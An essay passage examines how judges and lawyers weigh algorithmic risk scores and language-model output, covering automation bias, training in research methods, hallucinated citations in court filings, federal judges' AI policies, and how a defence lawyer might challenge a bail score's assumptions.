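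Other recent experiments put a language model in the judge's place, so they cannot show how a judge would respond to a model's advice. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, and found that precedent strongly influenced its rulings. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences chosen by models and by judges, and found that every model deviated less from the judges' average than the judges did. The paper suggests that well-prompted models may therefore sentence more accurately than people, but this does not follow if the judges' average is too harsh or too lenient.

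No experiment has yet given sitting judges a language model's recommendations in specific cases, some of them wrong, and told half of the judges that the advice came from a law clerk. If the judges who were told this caught more of the mistakes than the judges who knew the advice came from a model, the second group would be showing automation bias.

### Why a survey and a courtroom might disagree

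A 15-point change in the probability of prison seems large compared with the effects in field studies, where Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find at most modest effects on judges' decisions. The choice of cases may explain part of the difference. Kennedy left out defendants with very high or very low COMPAS scores, Trail chose cases that real parties had disputed, and Skeem wrote one that could go either way. Many court cases are much clearer. If a score changes the decision in 15% of close cases and in none of the others, and a third of all cases are close, it changes 5% of decisions overall. The effect would then look modest in a field study even if judges responded to the score exactly as they had in the experiment.

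Survey respondents also have less information to weigh against the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that experiments simplify the information available to real judges. Kennedy's respondents had only a few lines about each defendant, so a forecast based on thousands of cases added a great deal. A bail judge may also have a police report, hear arguments from both lawyers and see the defendant in person.

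Rating scales can also exaggerate the difference, because they record small shifts that would not change most yes-or-no orders. The stakes in court also differ from those in a survey, but their effect is harder to predict. A real judge might follow high scores more closely than a survey respondent would, because she wants to avoid blame, or she might read the file more carefully and rely less on the score.

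## Does lack of training in research methods explain the pattern?

Most of the experiments on model advice measured how far lawyers and judges moved towards a forecast, not whether they could tell a good forecast from a bad one. Critics think legal professionals generally can't tell the difference because few of them have studied research methods, and that they therefore accept or reject models entirely. Robbennolt (2002) makes a similar argument about social science in *Evaluating Empirical Research Methods*. She writes that people who use studies in law and policy tend to take the results at face value, or to reject them because the study missed some variable or did not look like a real trial. She blames a lack of training and a preference for welcome results.

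According to the training explanation, a judge who cannot assess a method relies on other things, such as the expert's credentials, the precision of the number or whether the result suits her. These do not show which part of the model is weak, so she trusts or distrusts all of it.

Lack of training can explain all-or-nothing responses only if judges are bad at spotting flaws and, when they can't assess a method, rely on other cues that push them towards full acceptance or full rejection. Trained judges must also respond differently from untrained ones to the same evidence under the same rules. All-or-nothing responses may be less common than critics assume, since the bail and sentencing studies found little sign that judges generally accept or reject scores entirely.

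Even in theory, it is doubtful that relying on cues leads to extreme responses. Suppose a judge can't follow a groundwater model but thinks the professor who built it is fairly credible, so she moves her own estimate halfway towards the professor's. She trusts the model only partly, but still uncritically, because she relies equally on a well-measured flow rate and a guess about the size of the leak.

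### What judges and law students know

The best-known evidence on judges' knowledge is *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), a telephone survey of a representative sample of 400 American state judges. The researchers asked the judges what the *Daubert* criteria meant and how they would apply them. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, Karl Popper's principle that a theory must be open to refutation.

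That figure comes from a 25-year-old survey and is hard to interpret without a comparison, since many working scientists might also struggle to explain falsifiability over the telephone. A judge who can't define the term may still see that a model needs testing, as the Sixth Circuit did when it told EPA to check its Lake Erie model against local measurements.

Studies of published opinions from about the same time found that judges examined expert evidence more actively than before *Daubert*, but still relied more on general acceptance than on the newer criteria. A judge doesn't need to understand a method to ask whether its field accepts it, so this reliance fits the idea that judges fall back on cues. Habit could also explain it, because general acceptance had been the usual test for decades.

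Law school does not seem to make up for this lack of training. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett compared the statistical and methodological reasoning of graduate students in several subjects. The students began at similar levels. According to Robbennolt, those in psychology and medicine improved dramatically over three years, while law students did not. Graduate training in chemistry did not help either, so the difference is not simply between science and law. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with causes that produce an effect in some people and not in others, and the researchers pointed out that legal training teaches no rules for reasoning about such causes. The study does not show how this omission affects judges' rulings.

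### Do judges notice flaws?

An experiment by Kovera and McAuliff (2000), *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, addresses this question more directly. They asked judges whether they would admit an expert's study of sexual harassment as evidence. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read about a version that lacked a control group, used a research assistant who knew what the researchers expected to find, or contained a confound, meaning a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. The experimenters also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

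About 17% of the judges would have admitted the study, and the flaws made no clear difference. Few judges mentioned a flaw when they explained their decisions (13% for the confound, 9% for the assistant and 8% for the missing control group). This is good evidence that judges often overlook problems of method.

The evidence gives less support to the rest of the explanation. More than 80% of the judges would have excluded the study, so their failure to notice flaws did not make them credulous. They may have excluded it for legal reasons, such as thinking that jurors could understand harassment without an expert. Whether the study had been peer reviewed also made no difference to their decisions. If they were relying on cues, peer review should have influenced them, because it is an obvious cue for someone who can't assess a method and the Supreme Court had told judges they could consider it.

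Some of the judges had a background in science, through their degrees, courses on scientific method or familiarity with a reference manual for judges. They rated the sound study more favourably than the other judges did and the confounded study less favourably, as better-calibrated judges would. But Robbennolt reports that they did no better with the missing control group or the assistant. They had also mostly chosen their own training, so they may already have been better at this kind of reasoning.

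Jurors can spot some flaws in a study without being scientists. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a case summary that included an expert's study. Participants rated the sound study above the version without a control group, but not above the versions with a confound or experimenter bias.

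Practising lawyers did worse than that in another experiment by Kovera and McAuliff, which Robbennolt describes. Flaws in a study did not affect the lawyers' ratings of its quality, and the lawyers seldom planned to raise the flaws in cross-examination. Social psychologists noticed differences in quality. The comparison suggests that training helps, but the study was in the psychologists' own field, and they might have done no better than the lawyers with a groundwater model.

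### Credentials and other cues

The clearest evidence that people fall back on cues comes from jurors. In a 1996 experiment by Joel Cooper and colleagues, an expert's credentials influenced jurors when the testimony was complex, but not when it was easy to understand. Valerie Hans and Michael Saks, in an essay for *Science & the Legal System* (Diamond and Lempert, 2018), report that people also rated expert evidence as better and more persuasive when they believed a judge had screened it. A judge who admits a model despite serious doubts may therefore make jurors trust it more.

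Courts also seem to use realism as a cue to a study's quality. Robbennolt says that judges have dismissed experiments on jurors because the participants were not real jurors in a real trial. It would be better to ask how real jurors would differ and whether the difference would change the result. Researchers who had tested students' understanding of death-penalty instructions later tested adults eligible for jury service, who made similar mistakes and in most respects did worse. The objection to using students was reasonable, but the student results had overstated jurors' understanding.

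Lawyers sometimes miss flaws in evidence that they could question without knowing statistics. A Texas court convicted Cameron Todd Willingham of murdering his children after arson experts testified that physical signs in his burnt house showed that someone had set the fire. Hans and Saks say that nobody had tested whether such signs could distinguish arson from an accident. When researchers did, they found that the signs could not. A leading organisation of fire investigators published a summary of these tests a month after the conviction, but in 12 years of appeals nobody asked a court to reconsider the testimony. Texas executed Willingham in 2004. To question the testimony, a lawyer only needed to know to ask whether anyone had checked the method on fires with a known cause, and a short course could teach that.

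### Finding fault with unwelcome results

Robbennolt's other explanation is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge a study's methods by whether one likes its result. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared states that had it with states that did not. For half of the participants, the experimenters switched which method went with which result. People on both sides thought better of whichever method had produced the answer they already believed.

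This could split people between acceptance and rejection even if they all had the necessary skills. Every study has a few faults, which people will miss if they welcome the result and read quickly, but will find if they dislike it and search. But in research that Robbennolt cites, people who disliked a result still recognised the study's strong parts, though they rated them lower than other people did.

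Richard Redding and N. D. Reppucci asked state judges and law students to rate research on the death penalty and deterrence. The students' attitudes to the death penalty affected four of their ratings, while the judges' attitudes affected only one, the weight the research should have in deciding the case. A background in science did not reduce the bias.

Scientists also show biased assimilation. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) found it among 75 journal reviewers who were asked to referee manuscripts. Jonathan Koehler found it among graduate students in the sciences. In his experiment, 83% of participants said that a study's result should not affect their opinion of its quality, and 64% said it had not. Participants who thought they had resisted the bias were as biased as those who admitted to it.

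If trained scientists also accept welcome studies too easily and pick apart unwelcome ones, lack of training cannot fully explain why judges do the same. Training might even make a judge better at attacking results she dislikes. It could still help where she has no strong preference, as may be true of many disputes over how a pollutant moves through soil.

### Justices who knew the error rate

The Supreme Court has sometimes ruled against the scientific evidence while understanding it reasonably well. *Legal Reasoning and Scientific Reasoning* (Ellsworth, 2011) discusses *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), in which the Court allowed psychiatrists to predict at a sentencing hearing that a murderer would be violent again. The American Psychiatric Association had told the justices that about two in three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence were wrong. The majority replied that the association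 had not claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". A statistics course would have taught the justices nothing they needed to know about that error rate. They thought that if a state could ask jurors to consider future danger, it could let experts testify about it.

Three years later, in *Lockhart v. McCree*, the Court considered whether excluding opponents of the death penalty from juries makes convictions more likely. Fifteen studies over thirty years, including surveys, simulations and research on actual jurors, indicated that it does. Justice Rehnquist found a flaw in one study after another until only one was left, then said that a constitutional ruling should not depend on a single study.

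Scientists would ask whether the flaws had anything in common. Suppose five studies each have a 30% chance of pointing the wrong way because of a flaw. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all five point the wrong way is only about 0.2% (0.3⁵ = 0.0024). If the studies share a flaw, the chance could be as high as 30%. Rehnquist ignored this difference by discarding the studies one at a time.

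Someone trained in research methods would probably not have made that mistake, so *Lockhart* gives the training explanation some support. But the Court accepted very poor evidence in *Barefoot* and rejected much better evidence in *Lockhart*, and both rulings favoured the state. Lack of training alone should produce errors in favour of both sides. The two cases fit biased assimilation better, although justices who believed in deferring to state legislatures might have ruled the same way without any bias about the research. Ellsworth had co-written research on jurors' attitudes to the death penalty, so she is not a neutral critic.

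She thinks that lawyers' distrust of statistics comes partly from the legal principle of personal responsibility. In an experiment she describes, student priests on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. The strength of their religious beliefs made little difference. A social scientist would conclude that being in a hurry strongly affects whether people help. But a judge deciding whether to blame one student for walking past has to treat him as someone who could have stopped, so she may not know what to do with the figures even if she understands them.

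Precedent can also stop judges from acting on research they understand. In 1970 the Supreme Court allowed juries of six, relying on very little evidence. Researchers then found that juries of twelve made better decisions. Ellsworth says that Justice Blackmun described this research accurately in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), but the Court used it to forbid juries of five while still allowing juries of six. Almost none of the research had compared five with six, and the obvious scientific conclusion was that the 1970 decision was wrong.

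### The hungry judge

Writers with and without training in research methods have accepted a famous study of judges without looking closely at its design. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues published an analysis of 1,112 decisions by Israeli judges on prisoners' requests for early release. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none just before a meal break, and about 65% again afterwards. The researchers blamed fatigue. Legal scholars and policy papers have used the "hungry judge" to argue that courts should consider algorithms, which don't get tired or hungry.

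The conclusion depends on the assumption that cases late in a session were no weaker than those at the start. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court staff and found that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to succeed, usually came last. Andreas Glöckner then showed by simulation that planning alone could produce a similar pattern. Granting a request took longer than refusing one, so a judge who has six minutes before lunch and can see from the file that the next case will take eight may leave it until afterwards. Refusals then collect at the end of the morning and successful requests at the start of the afternoon, even if hunger has no effect on her decisions.

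Danziger and colleagues replied that their result survived when they took legal representation into account, but they did not say how much smaller the effect became. These objections show that the data cannot separate the effect of hunger from the effect of how the court arranged its day, so hunger may still affect judges.

Lack of training probably explains why some legal writers missed the problem, although asking who decided the order of the cases requires no statistics. The psychologist Daniel Lakens made the simpler objection that if hunger affected people this much, society would fall into minor chaos every day just before lunch. But the study also impressed people who knew research well. Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate and an authority on errors of judgment, edited it for the journal, then described it in a bestselling book. Jennifer Doleac, one of the economists who studied Virginia's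 sentencing score, cited the effect of hunger on judges when she defended algorithms.

Lawyers who trusted a leading journal and a Nobel laureate were relying on sensible cues, which misled them in this case. They also liked the story because many of them already suspected that judges decide on more than the law. Their argument for algorithms had another flaw, which they could have noticed without statistical training. Even if hunger were the problem, an earlier lunch would be a simpler remedy than an algorithm.

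### Does training help?

Robbennolt cites research in which single courses in statistics, and even fairly short training sessions, improved people's reasoning. But this research did not measure how judges rule when they have a crowded calendar and two experts who disagree.

American judges can take science programmes lasting from an hour to six weeks. In 2018 Hans and Saks knew of no systematic test of whether these courses help judges understand the science in their own trials. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021), a national survey of judges, still described the effectiveness of extra training as unknown.

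Explaining a method during a trial doesn't always work either. In one experiment that Hans and Saks describe, people from a county jury pool had to decide from a two-by-two table whether a toxic substance had caused an illness. An epidemiologist explained how to read the table and calculate the relative risk, but none of the explanations improved their answers. But in another experiment, mock jurors understood scientific evidence better when they had checklists and notebooks. Doctors, who have far more training than jurors, sometimes misinterpret a positive mammogram even when they have all the figures they need.

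One remedy for biased assimilation requires hardly any teaching. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment with new instructions. Telling participants to be fair and objective made no difference, but the bias disappeared when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. A judge could apply this to a bail score by asking whether she would still object to the county's data if the score had come out low. The participants were students rating studies, so we don't yet know whether the technique would change a judge's rulings.

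Recent AI training mostly leaves the same gap between what people learn and what they do. The EU's AI Act introduced a requirement that organisations supplying or using AI systems make sure their staff have enough "AI literacy". *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) offers legal organisations a questionnaire for assessing a system's risks and benefits, including the danger of relying on it too much. Knowing about that danger may not be enough to prevent it, since a warning did not stop the medical students in the prescribing experiment from following false alarms.

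In the JudgeGPT experiment, by contrast, researchers assigned training at random and found that it changed how judges used the assistant. A similar experiment could test the claim about research methods directly. A judicial college might randomly assign 600 new judges to a week on research methods or a week on another subject. Six months later, each judge would read several case files containing models, some sound and some with a flaw that changed the result. The experimenters would also vary the expert's credentials and which side the result favoured. Each judge would write down her own estimate, see the model's, revise hers and then rule.

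Suppose untrained judges gave sound models an average weight of 0.5 and flawed ones 0.45, while trained judges gave them 0.6 and 0.2. Training would have helped judges tell the models apart. But lack of training would explain all-or-nothing responses only if the untrained judges' individual weights were mostly close to 0 or 1 and the trained judges' weights were not. If trained judges made better estimates but gave the same rulings as untrained judges, legal procedure would be a more likely cause. If both groups gave much more weight to results they liked, the more likely cause would be biased assimilation. The researchers should also follow the judges' real cases for a few years, because a judge who finds a flaw in an exercise may never look for one in a busy court.

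## Do lawyers and judges treat language models the same way?

Language models sometimes invent cases. A lawyer can check whether a case exists by searching for its name in a legal database, which takes a couple of minutes and requires no training in research methods. The use of language models in court therefore tests whether legal professionals check a model's output when doing so is easy.

### Counting invented citations

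Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about such inventions in 2025. He had about 1,600 by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The total was 2,184 on 12 October, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and 2,334 on 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

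The 2,334 decisions in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, are those in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Some ended in a warning, and many of the parties had no lawyer, so the figure is not a count of lawyers punished. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) reports an analysis by the legal website LawDistrict, which attributed 60% of the American cases to people representing themselves. Vaquill's count is almost the same, at 885 of 1,492 (59%). In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms.

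Lawyers still account for a growing number of cases. Vaquill counted 14 American entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. But nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepared with a language model, so we can't calculate an error rate from these numbers. The 361 cases in 2026 would be nearly 2% of 20,000 such filings, but less than 0.04% of a million.

The true number of invented citations is certainly higher than the count. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons: judges and opponents probably miss many of them, judges do not mention every one they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online.

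The number of cases per quarter has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall to better models and tools, and he does not think there are that many cases overall. He may be right, but part of the fall could be due to delays in finding cases. His total grew by over 700 between June and late November, while the third and fourth quarters account for only 493 cases. Decisions from late June cannot explain the whole difference, so he was evidently still finding older ones, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise too.

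Lawyers may also be making mistakes that are harder to notice. LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors and found that 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Anyone can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but they have to read the decision to discover that it was misdescribed.

The database is good evidence that some lawyers trust language models too much. It cannot show whether the profession splits into lawyers who trust the models uncritically and lawyers who reject them, because those who check every citation and those who refuse to use chatbots don't appear in it.

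### A Louisiana lawyer asks for corrections

One case is close to a textbook example of automation bias. A lawyer in a Louisiana personal injury case used the chatbot Claude to write a motion to exclude some of the evidence. According to the Straits Times, he told the court that a law clerk had found invented quotations in the first draft. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven more quotations that were missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

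The lawyer had good reason to check the chatbot's work because he knew it had already invented quotations for this motion, and he could have looked up the decisions. Someone with algorithm aversion would have stopped using the program at that point, but he asked it to fix the mistake.

He said he had believed the corrected version was accurate. This is plausible, because someone who did not care whether the quotations were real would have had little reason to ask for corrections. He may have thought Claude would look up each case, when it could have just written new quotations that sounded right. But he also had a motive to give this explanation, since it makes him look better than admitting he did not care.

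The lawyer most likely trusted the program to correct the quotations and also neglected his ordinary duty to read what he signs. Trust does not fully explain why he did not read the motion, because a lawyer who believed the quotations were now correct would still have had reason to check that the argument made sense. Haste may explain it, and the Straits Times reports that time pressure contributes to such mistakes. But once the clerk had found invented quotations, checking the new ones was the most urgent job left, even for a lawyer in a hurry.

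Other entries in Charlotin's database show that lawyers can make similar mistakes without trusting a model. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah case from 2025, an unlicensed law clerk got a nonexistent case from ChatGPT. The lawyers filed the petition without reviewing it and said they had not known the clerk had used AI. In *Ramirez v. Humala*, a New York lawyer filed four invented cases that a paralegal had found with AI tools. These lawyers relied on a colleague, as lawyers did long before chatbots. The entries look like automation bias, but the person who signed the document may not have known it relied on a model's output.

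Judge Edwards punished the lawyer for the quotations but still granted part of the motion. Charlotin says lawyers who file invented material sometimes win because they are right on the merits.

### How federal judges use language models

Judges now use these tools too, though most use them rarely. In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that just over 60% of these had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common tools were Westlaw's AI research service, which 38.4% had used, and ChatGPT, which 28.6% had used.

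Few judges said they used AI in their decisions. Of the 110 who answered a question about tasks, 30% said they used it for legal research. Five said it informed their decisions, two said they used it to make decisions, and two said they used it to draft orders or other documents for the case file.

In reply to the same question, 51% of the judges said they did not use AI in their work, but fifteen of them had reported using an AI tool a few questions earlier. Some may have forgotten occasional use, or may not think of an AI search on Westlaw as using AI. Judges who are embarrassed about using AI may also have left the survey unanswered. Even without these problems, a sample of 112 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

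The researchers also asked what judges allow their staff to do. On the multiple-choice question, the judges seem deeply divided, but some of their written comments describe very similar rules:

| Policy for staff | Share of judges | What one judge with this policy wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% | AI may not write orders or opinions |
| Permitted | 25.9% | Staff must verify everything AI produces |
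| Discouraged but not prohibited | 17.6% | Research only, with every source verified |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% | Clerks may use AI on Westlaw for research, but for nothing else |
| No official policy | 24.1% | Staff may not use AI for drafting court documents or legal analysis |

A clerk could work in much the same way for several of these judges, even though one says he encourages AI and another says he prohibits it. Jaitley and colleagues conclude that many judges do not think about AI in yes-or-no terms. Only some judges added comments, so it is unclear how many of the formal bans have exceptions. But the multiple-choice answers alone would have made the judges look far more polarised than they are.

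### The Mississippi order

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in Jackson, Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the lawsuit, quoted words that were not in the law, and cited declarations by people who did not exist or had never taken part in the case. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors, and he replaced the order without explaining them.

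After a senator asked about the order, Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), he explained that his chambers normally put every draft through several reviews, including a citation check, but that someone had filed this one too early. If so, the first order is evidence that office procedure failed, rather than that a judge read and believed a model's text.

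That explanation does not account for the replacement order, which still cited an appeals court decision that did not exist. Wingate incorporated that order into a longer-lasting injunction. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on a conservative commentary site, quotes the appeal ruling as saying that the false citation came to light at oral argument. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* gives the date set for that argument as 31 August 2026, more than a year after the original order. Like the Louisiana lawyer, Wingate knew that the first version contained made-up material and still issued a second version with a made-up citation. The citation also seems to have gone unnoticed through a year of litigation, although both sides had good reason to read the order closely.

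On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to a different judge. Wingate had called the errors clerical and said they did not affect his reasoning, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The appeal judges disagreed and complained that he had cut the false facts out of the order without explaining why it should stand without them, according to extracts in The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026). They thought he would find it hard to put his earlier views aside, and that sending the case back to him would lower public respect for the courts.

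The Fifth Circuit's reasons for removing Wingate went beyond his use of AI. It also held that he had misread the law and had accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments, which are mistakes a judge can make without a computer. The court sarcastically suggested that his "AI agent" might have been to blame for some of the legal reasoning, but it made no finding about who wrote what.

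Like Wingate, an Oklahoma state judge issued an order with invented citations. Dechert reports that the order cited two nonexistent cases and that the judge admitted using ChatGPT to research and write it. He apparently used the tool himself, so his order is better evidence than Wingate's that a judge can trust a chatbot too readily.

### Judges and lawyers who won't use them

Some judges have tried a language model and given it up. One judge in the Northwestern survey let law clerks test CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. The judge and clerks agreed that its risks outweighed its benefits for research and decisions, and the judge banned it for those purposes. Another judge described a clerk who wrote a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version, in which ten of the 11 cited cases were fake.

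Refusing to use that tool again would not be irrational algorithm aversion. Inventing ten out of 11 is a terrible result, and the clerk had done the job properly without help. But the test is weak evidence about other tools, especially those that search a database of real cases before they answer. The judge did not even know which program the clerk had used.

Tools built for lawyers also invent material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools did so at rates of 17% to 33%. The tools may have improved since then, but Vaquill reports that in April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, dealing with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted legal companies.

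A few judges have extended bans to the lawyers who appear before them. Two federal judges in Ohio, Michael Newman and Christopher Boyko, issued standing orders forbidding lawyers and self-represented people to prepare any filing with AI. Both exempted legal search engines such as Westlaw, but these search engines now include language models, which makes it harder to separate permitted tools from banned ones.

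The clearest example of wholesale rejection in the recent material is the National Law Review article on the Wingate case. It argues that lawyers who use generative AI for anything related to legal practice will eventually lose their licences, and says its author's firm was the first in the country to ban it. The article is also advertising for the firm. But most of the lawyers in Charlotin's database could have avoided trouble by looking up their citations.

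The best argument for a ban is that people are bad at checking a language model's output. A judge who expects busy clerks to skip the check one time in twenty may prefer them not to use the model, especially as she is responsible for every error in her orders. A ban also keeps confidential documents out of commercial software and makes junior lawyers practise their research. But it works only if people obey it. In 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion containing invented citations. A law school intern had used ChatGPT, although Neals had forbidden his staff to use generative AI for research or drafting. Someone therefore still has to check citations when there is a ban, and the more reliably they do so, the fewer errors are left for the ban to prevent.

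One judge in the survey avoids the problem with an informal rule that staff and lawyers may use AI, search Google or call their cousin, as long as the cases they cite are real and their arguments have merit.

### One bad source and the whole declaration

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), federal judge Laura Provinzino excluded an expert's entire declaration because of false citations. Minnesota was defending a law against deepfakes meant to influence elections, and it relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft it, and it cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He apologised and stood by his substantive points, but Provinzino refused to let the state file a corrected version.

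This looks like the all-or-nothing response that critics describe. Most of the declaration did not depend on the false citations, and Provinzino could have struck out only the affected passages. Another federal court did roughly that in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case from the same year, where an expert had cited a real article under a title and authors that Claude had invented. According to Charlotin's entry, the court struck part of the filing and treated the mistake as relevant to the expert's credibility.

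There is nevertheless a good case for excluding everything. A court cannot check most of what an expert says, so it has to judge her care by the few things it can check. Suppose one expert in ten is careless. Careless experts include an invented source in 30% of their declarations, and careful ones do so in 1%. Out of 1,000 declarations, 100 come from careless experts, and 30 of those contain an invented source. The other 900 come from careful experts, and nine of those contain one. A judge who finds an invented source can therefore be about 77% sure that its author is careless:

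30 ÷ (30 + 9) = 0.77

An expert also signs a declaration under penalty of perjury. If courts let experts replace invented sources without penalty, experts would have less reason to check their sources before signing, and the opposing side would have to check them instead.

The argument for excluding an expert's testimony is weaker when the judge can easily check the rest of it. An expert can be careless with references and still be right about the subject. If his remaining sources are real and support what he says, excluding his testimony punishes the party that hired him without making the decision more accurate. In *Kohls* the exclusion did little harm, because Provinzino refused to block the law anyway.

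She objected to Hancock's failure to verify what the AI gave him, not to his using AI for research. A careless research assistant could have caused the same ruling, so the case is poor evidence that judges throw out a model's output when they learn that the model is imperfect.

Courts have a range of responses between these two. In *USA v. Burke*, a Florida case, a lawyer who had used Westlaw's AI tools and GPT-4.5 filed a motion with 13 false quotations from case law. The judge dismissed the motion but told him to refile it without the false quotations. Other judges have issued warnings, ordered refunds to clients or suspended lawyers. LawDistrict criticises these responses as inconsistent, and similar mistakes do seem to receive very different penalties. Some of the variation is reasonable, since several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem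 promptly.

### Twenty citations and one score

A risk score gives a judge a single number, and she cannot check its accuracy when she has to decide. A brief written by a language model contains many separate claims, and a lawyer can check most of them right away. If two of the 20 cases it cites are fake, the lawyer can delete them, see whether the argument still works, and keep the rest. It is therefore easier to accept part of a language model's output than part of a score, and nothing in court procedure prevents this.

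Lack of statistical training cannot explain the invented citations either, because every lawyer learns to look up a case. The only technical fact a lawyer needs to know is that a chatbot can produce a convincing reference without finding a source. By May 2026, Judge Edwards thought ignorance of such risks was "no longer an excuse".

Better models will not remove the need to look. Suppose a tool invents only one citation in 100, and each citation is equally likely to be the false one. The chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one invention is:

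1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

If the rate falls to one in 1,000, the chance is still about 2%, so a lawyer who files 50 such briefs a year should expect to cite an invented case about once a year. Checking 20 citations at three minutes each takes an hour, which is worthwhile for a lawyer who might otherwise face a fine or a suspension, even when the tool is nearly always right. But a lawyer who has checked 30 briefs in a row without finding a mistake will be tempted to skip checking the next one.

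These cases also make it less likely that a statistics course alone would change how lawyers handle risk scores. The lawyers in Charlotin's database knew how to do a much simpler check, looking up the cases they cited, and did not do it. They may be unusually careless, since careful lawyers do not end up in the database. But a lawyer who does not look up her own citations is unlikely to ask which years of data went into a county's bail score, even if she understands the question well.

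## Can a lawyer get at a model's assumptions?

To challenge the bail score a county calculated for her client, a defence lawyer must obtain the model, or enough of it to see how it works, and find an assumption she can dispute. She must then show that the score depends on that assumption and offer an alternative she can defend. Finally, she must connect the resulting difference in the score to a legal rule, because a judge can't change a ruling merely because the modeller might reasonably have made another choice.

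### Rearrest or conviction

In an invented example, a county's tool gives the client a 36% risk of reoffending and labels everyone at 30% or above "high risk". The lawyer gets the records behind the figure. They cover 1,000 people with the same score as her client, and police rearrested 360 of them, once each. The tool therefore treats every arrest as a new crime. She looks up the 360 arrests in the court files and finds that 150 led to no conviction. If the county had counted only convictions, the risk would be:

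(360 − 150) ÷ 1,000 = 21%

Her client would then no longer be high risk.

The prosecutor has a good reply, which is that convictions undercount offending. Witnesses withdraw, prosecutors drop minor cases, and police never catch many offenders. To reach the cut-off, the county needs only 90 more reoffenders than the 210 whom courts convicted. Some may be among the 150 people who were arrested but not convicted, and others among the 640 whom police never arrested:

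| Who counts as a reoffender | People in 1,000 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rearrested | 360 | High risk |
| Everyone convicted | 210 | Not high risk |
| Everyone convicted, and half of the other people arrested | 285 | Not high risk |
| The same 285, and 5% of the people never arrested | 317 | High risk |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, but the lawyer has shown the judge that the label depends on a guess about undetected crime.

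The prosecutor could also defend the label by arguing that the county chose its cut-off with arrests in mind. If the same share of arrests leads to conviction at every score, a 30% risk of rearrest corresponds to a 17.5% risk of conviction (0.3 × 210 ÷ 360), and the client's 21% is still above that. To win, the lawyer needs a reason to keep the cut-off at 30% while applying it to convictions instead of arrests. She has one if the law allows detention only when the defendant has at least a 30% risk of committing a crime, since being arrested is not the same as committing a crime. If the law refers to the risk of rearrest, her arithmetic is still right but she loses.

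A lawyer who trusted the tool completely would never have asked for the records. One who expected a sound model to contain no guesswork would have stopped on learning that this one used arrests to measure crime, and would have told the judge to ignore the score. The judge would not have learned whether using arrests made any difference. A lawyer who thinks it wrong to jail anybody because of a score might show that the label changes, but she would have no alternative to offer, because she objects to the 21% as much as to the 36%.

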